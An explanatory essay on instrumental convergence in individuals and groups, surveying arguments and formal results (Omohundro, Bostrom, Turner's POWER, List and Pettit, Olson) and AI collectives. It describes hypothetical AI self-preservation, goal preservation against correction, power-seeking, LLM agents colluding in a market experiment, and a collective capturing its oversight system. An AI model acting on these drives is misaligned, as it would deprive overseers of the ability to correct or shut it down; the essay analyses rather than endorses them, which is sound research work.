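# Instrumental convergence in groups: whether collectives seek survival, resources and control over their own membership

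## The original argument and what it assumes

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want many of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as winning chess games or curing a disease. An instrumental sub-goal is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve a final goal, as a commuter may want a car only to get to work. The usual candidates for shared sub-goals are survival, keeping one's final goal unchanged, self-improvement and resources.

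Researchers concerned with advanced AI developed the argument for a single agent with one goal. It is harder to apply to groups. A firm, a committee or a team of AI agents may protect its existence, its money and its control over who belongs, but the argument can explain this only if the group has procedures that give it a goal and decisions of its own. Even a single agent must meet several conditions for the argument to apply.

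In this argument, words like "want" describe how an agent acts and do not imply that it has an inner life. Salib (2026) remarks in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system that can carry out complex plans towards an objective will act as if it had goals and fears. The same reading works for a firm.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His favourite example is a robot that cares only about chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes what this robot would do if it always chose the actions it expected to win the most games.

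A robot whose goal is to win games can't win them if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the general argument that an agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Now suppose someone offers to change the robot's goal so that it also cares about checkers. The robot's current goal gives it a reason to refuse, because it would play less chess after the change. The argument for goal preservation is just that an agent is more likely to serve its present goal later if it still has that goal.

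Self-improvement pays because a better search algorithm costs effort once and helps in every game afterwards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds a caution. A modification that subtly shifted the robot's goal would do harm for just as long, so the robot would study itself closely before changing anything. (Salib, as his title announces, rejects this sub-goal.)

The case for wanting resources is the easiest of the four to make. More computing power would help the chess robot, as would money for chess books and tutors, and more energy, matter and time would help with almost any other goal.

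Bostrom combined these into what he named the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue something without feeling an urge to, as people do when they file a tax return.

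Both writers allow exceptions, mostly to goal preservation. Omohundro thinks a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom notes that an agent may do better by adopting a new final goal of honouring its commitments, if others can verify the change and will then make agreements with it.

The drive to survive has an exception that matters more for groups. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the stronger to pursue the goal. Under this argument, an agent has reason to protect its goal, and to protect a particular body or program only so far as the goal depends on it. Omohundro partly answers this by arguing that even an agent with many copies will usually want to go on existing,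 because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

### What has to be true first

The agent needs a final goal that stays the same while it plans. Omohundro expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel, and rivals can learn to exploit this. He concludes that capable systems will come to behave like maximisers of expected utility, choosing the option with the best average result when each possible result is weighted by its probability. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same model of an agent but doubts this argument for it. Omohundro himself observes that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, which is a further reason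 to doubt the argument when the agent is a group.

The argument also assumes foresight. The robot resists being unplugged only if it can work out that it can't play chess without power. In 2018, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches, so the program could never find a plan that involves the outside world. That seems right for a program that searches only board positions, but the objection doesn't apply to an agent whose model of the world includes the plug.

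The argument also assumes that the available options differ in how much they let the agent do later. If every choice today led to the same set of choices tomorrow, the agent would have no instrumental reason to prefer one over another. Being switched off is the most restrictive option, since it leaves the agent only one option forever. The formal measure POWER captures this difference in what an agent can still do.

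Finally, the benefits of pursuing the sub-goal have to outweigh the drawbacks. This condition is easy to overlook if one asks only whether survival or money would help.

### Useful, but not worth pursuing

Bostrom's statement of the thesis uses the word "implying" to infer one claim from another. Thorstad (2026) separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The usefulness claim, which Thorstad calls "Goal Realization", is that certain sub-goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals. The pursuit claim ("Goal Pursuit"), which Bostrom infers from it, is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those sub-goals.

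The usefulness claim is about goals taken one at a time, but agents have several goals, and what serves one can undermine another. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of his goals, but he would not do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

An agent with a single goal can still have reason not to pursue resources that would help it. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources first would delay the milk.

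The table uses invented numbers to show how one of the two claims can be true when the other is false. An agent has one of five final goals and three options: stop for good, act now with what it has, or gather extra resources and then act. Each figure is the percentage chance that the agent achieves its goal. Gathering takes time and may go wrong, which lowers the chance by 15 percentage points whatever the goal is. The last column shows the chance if the agent received the same resources without having to gather them.

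| Final goal | Stop | Act now | Gather, then act | Resources as a gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0 | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Keep a garden alive | 0 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| Win a chess tournament | 0 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Prove a hard theorem | 0 | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Keep electricity use below a low limit | 100 | 60 | 45 | 60 |

Extra resources help with four of the five goals, so the usefulness claim holds here. But with a 15-point penalty for gathering them, only the theorem-prover should do so. If the penalty were 4 points, gathering would be the best option for four of the five goals, even though the goals themselves hadn't changed. The same table gives stronger support for survival, because stopping is the worst choice for four of the goals and those agents lose no points by staying switched on.

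Gallow argues that a drawback is simply something the agent does not want, so anyone who replies that a very capable agent could get resources with few drawbacks is assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to do without. I think this overlooks drawbacks such as delay, which is bad for nearly any goal with a deadline and which a more capable agent does reduce. Gallow's answer works well for drawbacks like the one in Thorstad's example, where what counts against robbing the bank is that it is robbery.

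Gallow also tested the pursuit claim by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices those desires would make rational. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. His analysis therefore supports only one of the four classic sub-goals, goal preservation.

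Thorstad adds that even the pursuit claim doesn't specify *how much* of a thing agents will seek. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He argues that predictions of AI catastrophe require the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the leading arguments do not establish this claim.

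### An early proof about resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was an early attempt to state the argument about resources mathematically. Its model is a universe of separate regions. An agent acts in each region, and some actions require resources while some produce them. The agent cares about how certain regions end up and is indifferent to the others.

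The argument centers on a "cheap lunch", which is a plan for one region that may use resources for a while but eventually replaces them and yields something new. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later return it. If the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal plan takes something from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

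This proves that the agent will pursue resources. The fourth condition is built in, because a cheap lunch by definition returns at least the resources it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the real world is full of cheap lunches for a powerful enough agent, and they conclude that the agent will trade with others only while trade brings in more than taking would. But their model accounts for other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict their responses. It also places the agent outside its own environment, which makes survival awkward to represent.

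### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney's analysis is more general. He asks what we can predict about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its final goal. He models this ignorance by giving each possible outcome a random value. The model favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of values except indifference to everything.

The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each plan gives every outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

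In the clearest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more. An agent gives up nothing by choosing the wider position and may gain, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the wider position extends the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, a random agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival fits the first pattern if we assume, as an idealisation, that a living agent can always do nothing and so get whatever would have happened had it died. Tarsney uses this assumption to recover survival, a sub-goal that Gallow could not find.

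Real choices seldom look like this, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney can extend the comparison to these choices by ignoring which outcomes an agent controls, so that control over two outcomes counts the same as equal control over two others. This weakens the predictions. Unless a position is wider in every respect, a random agent may be no more likely to choose it than a position that is narrower in this looser sense.

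He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power is right for every agent. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome and get the other two at even odds. Another lets it give one outcome a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, and values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, expects 1 from the first option and 0.8 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, and values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 0.5 and 0.6. The two agents prefer different options, so any ranking of the options by power is wrong for at least one of them.

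This problem shrinks as the power an agent can gain approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal. Almost-absolute power is almost as good. If gathering in the table above gave every goal a 99% chance before subtracting the 15 points lost by gathering, the result would be 84%. That beats acting now for the gardener and the chess player as well as the theorem-prover, but the milk-fetcher would still do better to go straight to the shop. Tarsney makes the same exceptions, for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power requires a large sacrifice.

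So the prediction is strongest for an agent with a real chance of controlling nearly everything. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many agents, like the present human one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to that much control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. He says convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world, which is the situation of most groups and their members.

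One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and stop deferring, power becomes at least partly competitive. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

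## From a group's goal to its members' actions

A committee's members may disagree, so it needs a way to turn their opinions into a goal. It then needs them to act on that goal even when they would rather do something else. The chess robot has neither problem, because it starts with a goal and its parts carry out whatever it decides.

### Three consistent workers, one inconsistent committee

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a company that belongs to its employees. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss, and not otherwise. They vote like this:

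| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's votes are consistent, because each rejects one of the three reasons and so rejects the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each reason, and a majority still rejects the sacrifice that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the same pattern in courts, where a panel of judges can find by majority that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, yet also find by majority that the defendant is not liable.

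The committee can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the three reasons or only on the sacrifice, but its decision depends on which it chooses, even though the three members' opinions stay the same. If it votes on the reasons and lets the answers decide, the workers give up the pay rise. If it votes on the sacrifice, they keep it.

List and Pettit prove that this problem is general. No procedure can do all of the following: allow any combination of opinions that the members might consistently hold, give every member's vote the same weight, settle every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a set of collective opinions that is complete (it takes a side on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from it). A committee that votes only on the reasons gives up the uniform rule, because it doesn't count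 members' opinions on the sacrifice itself, and a committee that lets its chair decide everything gives up equal weight.

The same thing can happen to a group that decides questions months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces a tax cut in January and more defence spending in June, and in September must decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three members, and the budget can cover either promise, but not both, without other spending cuts. One member supports both promises and the cuts needed to pay for them. The second supports only the tax cut, the third supports only the defence spending, and both oppose cutting other spending. Each promise passes by two votes to one and the spending cuts fail by two votes to one, so the party has a programme it can't carry out. The party needs a procedure for deciding which of its earlier votes to keep before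 it can have a goal that could give it reasons to seek money or power.

### Crowds, coalitions and group agents

Many groups have no such procedure. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The pedestrians on a street are just a collection of people. Workers on strike act together, but List still locates the agency in each worker. Firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right.

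The strikers are a coalition, which is a group of agents with separate final goals who act together while it serves each of them. The members have reason to keep the coalition going for as long as it helps them, but the coalition has no reason of its own to continue, because it has no goal beyond theirs.

A group agent has procedures that give it goals and decisions distinct from those of any one member. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins judges whether a group is an agent solely by its decision procedure, which must take in different reasons from those that members use when deciding for themselves, and process them in a different way. A three-person committee that decides by counting votes passes this test, because no worker makes up her own mind by counting three people's opinions. By the same test, strikers who elect a committee with power to call off the strike have begun to turn their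 coalition into a group agent.

A group agent can also decide something that none of its members wants. For example, the workers lose their pay rise if they vote on the reasons.

### When the group gains and the member loses

People still have to carry out a decision like that, and their interests can differ from the group's. In *The Normativity of Group Agents*, Lewis-Martin gives the example of sales targets, which are good for a firm but bad for the mental health of the staff who have to meet them. The chess robot doesn't have this problem, because the arm that moves the pawn has no interests.

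The economist Mancur Olson set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose each member of a ten-person group can contribute $3 to a shared project, and each contribution brings every member, including the giver, a benefit worth $1. Each $3 contribution then produces $10 in benefits, so the group does best if everyone contributes. But the giver gets back only $1 of the $3.

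| Other members who contribute | Payoff to a member who contributes | Payoff to a member who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

A member is better off by 2 if she keeps her money, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody contributes and each gets 0 instead of 7. This is the free-rider problem. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless their group is quite small or something forces or rewards them.

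For a group, then, the usefulness claim can be true while the pursuit claim is false for a reason that doesn't arise with a single agent. Trying to become a billionaire is a bad bet for Gallow. In the group's case, the benefits are more than three times the costs, but nobody acts because most of the benefits would go to other people.

### Closing the gap

A group's members may happen to share its goal already, and they can do so without being selfless. Suppose a member values each benefit to someone else at some fraction of an equal benefit to herself. A contribution costs her 3, and brings 1 to her and a total of 9 to the other nine members. It is worth more to her than it costs if the fraction is above two-ninths, or about 22%. In a group of a hundred on the same terms, about 2% would be enough.

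If members don't care that much, the group can change their incentives. A fine of more than 2 for not contributing makes contributing the better choice. If the group catches only half of those who shirk, the fine has to be more than 4. Lewis-Martin lists other pressures that keep people working for groups whose aims they dislike, such as fear of poverty, the expectations of family and friends, and the belief that everyone has a duty to contribute to society. Division of labour also helps keep them working, since people who see only their own task may not know what it is for.

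Or the group can admit only people who care enough. It then has to tell sincere applicants from those who want the benefits without contributing. If the group can also expel people, members have an incentive to contribute. If the ten members contribute every year and can shut a shirker out of the benefits, a member who shirks gains 2 once and loses 7 in every later year.

Somebody still has to collect the fines and vet the applicants, and each member would rather leave that work to the others. But voting for a rule takes much less effort than enforcing one. If the ten can adopt a binding rule that fines every shirker, all of them should vote for it even if they are entirely selfish, because each expects 7 with the rule and 0 without it. They should still vote for it if enforcement reduces each member's payoff by 1. So people who would never contribute unprompted can have good reason to support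 a rule that makes them contribute, as long as their group has a procedure for making binding decisions.

### Membership as a group's version of self-improvement

These methods would help with nearly any goal that needs more than one person's work. For example, a cartel needs members who charge the agreed prices, and a charity needs members who turn up.

Membership also affects what the group's goal is. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that majority voting avoids the dilemma when the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are at one end and those who say no are at the other. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority, so the group's opinions match hers and are consistent if hers are.

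The three workers can't line up this way. Each is alone in rejecting one of the reasons, so whoever stands in the middle will disagree with the workers on both sides about that reason. If worker 2 is replaced by someone who agrees with worker 1 about everything, the majority finds the danger serious and the loss bearable but thinks the guard would not work, and it rejects the sacrifice, which is consistent. But the majority's opinion of the guard has changed, so a committee that votes on the reasons would now keep the pay rise it would have given up before. By choosing one member, a group can make its opinions more stable and also change them.

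The thesis is that shaping membership and incentives does for a group what self-improvement and goal preservation do for a single agent. A group that recruits able members and gives them reason to work becomes better at whatever it does. If it admits only people who share its goal, it is less likely to replace that goal in a later vote. The other two classic sub-goals, survival and acquiring resources, also have counterparts in groups.

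| Sub-goal of a single agent | Counterpart in a group | Why a member might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Keeping the group and its procedures going as members leave | She may do better if the group closes and divides its assets |
| Keeping its final goal | Screening new members and protecting the rules that turn votes into decisions | She may want a different goal, and gain by admitting allies |
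| Self-improvement | Recruiting abler members, training them, and changing their incentives | An abler newcomer may take her place |
| Resources | Collecting dues, funds or computing power for common use | She would rather that others paid |

The analogy is weakest for goal preservation, because a group may contain a minority that has always wanted a different goal, whereas no part of the chess robot wants to play checkers. A change of members or of voting rule gives that minority a chance to change the group's goal.

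Lewis-Martin gives a different argument for expecting groups to maintain themselves. A group is like an organism in that its parts keep changing while its organisation stays the same, and it lasts only if its own activity keeps renewing it. Any group must therefore at least keep itself going, and this limits what else it can do. A clothing company can pay extra for ethically sourced cloth if it is successful enough, but the pressure to buy cheaper cloth never goes away. Lewis-Martin expects moral conditions inside groups to worsen unless something in their environment prevents it. The examples are mostly competing businesses, where this prediction is most plausible. The argument gives less reason to expect the same decline in a group with a secure income and no rivals.

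### Is there really a group that wants anything?

One objection is that a group's goals change too easily to give it lasting reasons for anything. Omohundro's driver, whose preferences run in a circle, seems an odd person, but three ordinary people can produce the same result by voting:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
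| Member 2 | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| Member 3 | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

Members 1 and 3 prefer Memphis to New York, members 1 and 2 prefer New York to Chicago, and members 2 and 3 prefer Chicago to Memphis. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises it much as List and Pettit's theorem generalises the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit compare the two theorems in a later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004).

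The paradox is a good reason not to assume that a group has a stable goal, but a group may still have one. The theorems show only that no procedure of a certain kind works for every possible combination of opinions. Real groups often use other kinds of procedure, or have members whose opinions can be combined consistently. Members can also come to agree after they join. *Group Actors* (Gehring and Marx, 2023) cites research on European Union committees whose members seek consensus to a surprising degree and whose newcomers pick up the habit. It also cites research on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions committees, which seem to follow precedent fairly consistently despite hostile conditions. If instability is a real threat, members who like the present goal have one more reason to control who joins.

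Another objection is that describing what a group wants is only another way of describing what its members want. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might just be short for a statement about its managers and shareholders. Many political scientists work on this assumption, treating a parliament as a place where members bargain and vote. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions.

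List replies that we should accept that agents exist if we need them for our best explanations, just as physicists accept electromagnetic fields. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union. If nobody can explain a firm's behaviour as well without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. The argument doesn't extend to the pedestrians, since nobody explains anything by treating them collectively as an agent.

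Gehring and Marx add that several different majorities on the Security Council could pass the same resolution, and that a decision often survives the arrival of a new member. An explanation that names the particular people who voted leaves this out. I think the workers are an even clearer example. If they vote on the reasons and lose their pay rise, it is false that they made the sacrifice because they wanted to.

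A sceptic can answer that the workers wanted to keep to their procedure. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they keep to it when it costs them money, and the explanation will be about shared goals, incentives or selection. So even with an account of the group's goal, we still need to explain its members' motives. When a charity resists closure, its staff may simply want their salaries. The case for a goal held by the charity is stronger if it would keep resisting with different staff, or if the staff resist even though it leaves them worse off.

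### Collections of AI agents

Two recent lines of work apply these ideas to AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task humans routinely do, could first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, and a third analyse the trend, producing a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Citing List and Pettit, they suggest that such agents could form group agents, as people do when they form corporations. The agents could also just trade in a market, with no common goal.

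Tomašev and colleagues note that the members of an AI collective may be copies of one model, which should reduce conflict between them. Copying would be an easy way to get members who share a goal, but whether they share one depends on what the goal is. Ten copies share a goal if they all aim to get the same theorem proved, but if each aims to get a high score for itself, they have ten separate goals and face the free-rider problem just as ten people would.

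Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, extend the single-agent argument by claiming that agents which behave well alone may form new goals within coalitions when they interact repeatedly. Their formal model, which has the same structure as Olson's problem, compares the outcome that is best for all the players together with what one player could gain by departing from it. In the ten-member example, that gain is 9 minus 7, or 2. A sanction larger than the biggest such gain removes every player's reason to depart. To impose it, an institution has to detect violations, judge the evidence and enforce the penalty. *Institutional AI* proposes writing the rules as a public graph in which an agent can move from active to warned, fined or suspended, and can earn its way back to active.

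A companion experiment, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested pairs of language-model agents running competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and larger quantities lowered prices. In earlier research, agents in this setting had learned to divide up the products and stop competing, without being told to. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written prohibition in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When software monitored the market and imposed penalties, the rate fell to 5.6%. The result suggests that enforced incentives can change what AI agents do when a written rule alone does not, although the same team designed and tested the enforcement system, and two firms are a small group.

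Two firms earn the highest combined profit by colluding, at their customers' expense. The penalties in the experiment therefore worked against the firms' common interest, whereas the fine on shirkers in the free-rider example serves the common interest of the ten members. Incentives can hold a group together or break it up, depending on who sets them and for what purpose.

Both frameworks leave those choices to human designers. Tomašev and colleagues would select agents by making them meet safety standards before entering a market. As incentives, agents would put down a deposit that they forfeit for harmful behaviour, and would lose access if they break trust. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a collective could gain enough power to resist correction, and that it might capture the system that governs it and disable that system's safeguards or turn them into weapons. The collective could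 then use the entry rules and penalties to choose and motivate members for its own goal.

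## Power among agents with separate goals: a theorem and a gridworld experiment

Tarsney left open whether other agents must lose power when one agent gains it. Work that Alexander Turner and others published in 2021 and 2022 gives a partial answer for agents with separate goals. The work uses POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. The capitals distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense.

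### POWER for one agent

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values spending one step there. A reward function lists the rewards of all the states and represents the agent's final goal. Later rewards count for less, because a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about its next move, and it plans further ahead as γ approaches 1.

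For a state s, the definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step, so it stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

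Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left switches it off, and it stays in a state called Off forever. Going right takes it into a room where it chooses between two final states, A and B, and then stays in that state forever. Each of the three final states is worth either 0 or 1 per step, with equal probability, so the agent could have any of eight goals.

In Off, the agent gets 1 under four of the eight goals, so its POWER is 0.5. In the room, it gets 1 unless A and B are both worth 0, which happens under two goals, so its POWER is 0.75. Turner and colleagues let rewards take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. POWER is then 1/2 in Off and 2/3 in the room, and a choice among n final states gives n/(n + 1).

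They also count how many goals favour each option. In the example, three goals favour the room, one favours Off, and four are ties. The goal that favours Off assigns 1 to Off and 0 to A and B. If we swap the values of Off and A, we get a goal that favours the room. The main theorems generalise this swap. Suppose one option leads to a copy of everything that another leads to, and perhaps more, and the agent can't reach either set of states any other way. Then, for any goal, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger option as favour the smaller one.

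Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run tend to avoid being switched off. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, whereas a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, though few resemble the game's real scoring.

The option with more POWER is not always the one that most goals favour. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is best with probability 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is best with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals. Suppose position X is worth 1 under one goal and 0.5 under two others, while position Y is worth 0.6 under all three. X has the higher average,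 about 0.67, but two of the three goals favour Y.

### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad thinks these theorems do little to show that AI is dangerous, since an agent can resist being switched off without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others.

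Thorstad also argues that the prediction depends on how the modeller divides up the states. He imagines replacing Off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, its POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 2/3 for the room. The theorem then implies that Dreamland is the better choice for most goals.

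If this conclusion is right, offering agents a Dreamland is an easy way to make them harmless. The natural way to avoid the conclusion is to count the ten states as roughly one, since a sensible agent wouldn't care much which sheep it counted. But that means dropping the assumption that every rearrangement of rewards matters equally, which the argument about shutdown depends on.

Turner found a related limit. Instrumental convergence mostly disappears if agents can have any goal about the whole history of what they do and observe, instead of only goals about the state they are in. Some groups seem to have goals about history. The workers who keep to a voting procedure that costs them their pay rise appear to care about how they decide as well as what they decide.

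Rearranging an agent's rewards also tells us little about the goals it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with it. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection is strong against predictions of what a particular agent will do, but weaker against the theorems as a description of which situations leave an agent able to pursue many different goals.

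### When other players act too

A lone agent can tell what is achievable from the state it is in, but someone working on a team project can't, because the result also depends on her teammates. She could get exactly what she wants if they followed her instructions, and very little if they sabotaged her work. Usually they have their own goals, which partly agree with hers.

In 2021, Stavrianos extended the POWER measure to games with several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, with Turner as his mentor. Turner first considered measuring what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts. They settled on a definition that measures how well a player could do when the other players' strategies are held fixed.

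The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player receives a type, which determines how much they value each outcome, and the players know how likely each combination of types is. They then choose actions at the same time. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type, and it can include choosing at random. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, player i's POWER is:

POWER(i, σ) = average over i's types of [the highest expected reward i could get from any action, if the others follow σ]

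What player i actually does has no effect on this figure.

For example, suppose one player hides a coin in her left or right hand and another guesses where it is. If the guess is correct, the guesser gets 1 and the hider gets 0. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. The table shows each player's POWER under different strategies.

| Hider chooses left | Guesser says left | Hider's POWER | Guesser's POWER | Total |
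|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | Always | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the hider loses every round, but her POWER is 1 because she could win every round by switching hands. The guesser is less predictable in the third row than in the second, which lowers the hider's POWER from 1 to 0.5. The guesser's POWER stays at 0.7 because it depends only on the hider's habits.

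The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number, c, for every combination of types and actions. In the coin game, c is 1. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs always add up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player, whatever their type, is responding as well as possible to the others.

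The proof is short. A player's POWER is the reward from her best response, so it is at least as large as the reward she expects from her actual strategy. The players' expected rewards add up to c, so their POWERs add up to at least c. The sum exceeds c only if some player could have done better by changing her strategy. If no player could have, the sum is exactly c and the strategies are an equilibrium.

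Stavrianos calls the broader idea "power-scarcity". Players who play badly leave one another opportunities, which count towards everyone's POWER. These opportunities disappear as the players improve. Once everyone is playing as well as possible, total POWER is fixed, so one player can have more only if another has less. He links this to the conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they become sufficiently advanced.

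The constant-sum condition requires the players' goals to be directly opposed. If one player's type makes her want the coin found, the other's must make him want it hidden. If their types were independent, so that any goal of hers could occur with any goal of his, their rewards could add up to c in every case only if neither player's rewards depended on type. The theorem therefore doesn't cover players whose goals are simply unrelated.

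At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much POWER as in the best case. That can't be right for every set of strategies, because players with identical goals can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two colleagues each get 1 if they meet at the office, 2 if they meet at a café, and 0 if they miss each other. If each always goes to the office, neither can do better than 1 by changing plans alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although the best case is 2.

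A follow-up post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, proposes a second measure, which tracks how much a player affects a chosen outcome. This measure was meant for use alongside POWER to study power-scarcity.

### Is the theorem obvious?

A commenter on the post, adamShimi, thought the mathematics was correct but proved the obvious point that if the players can't all win, one player's better play leaves less for the others.

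Turner replied that he had not found the theorem obvious. He had expected the players' POWERs to add up to the same number however well they played, and at first he didn't believe Stavrianos's result. He also saw value in using the single-agent theorems' notion of power to prove what people already believed about competition. After rereading the post, adamShimi admitted initially missing that POWER measures how well one player could do while the others' play stays fixed, and was now a bit more excited about the definition.

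Another reader found it strange that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, since bad play doesn't make the players better off overall, and suggested counting only each player's share of a fixed total. Turner thought this would hide the real opportunities that bad players give one another. Both have a point. Two beginners at chess can each be in a position to beat the other, but no outcome gives both of them what they want. Total POWER therefore doesn't measure how well the players could do together, which is usually what we want to know about a group.

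Turner also mentioned that the definition omits influence gained by changing what others will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel has fewer actions available, but she can force the other to swerve. The definition can't count this influence because it treats the other driver's strategy as given. A group that fines shirkers is also changing what other people have reason to do.

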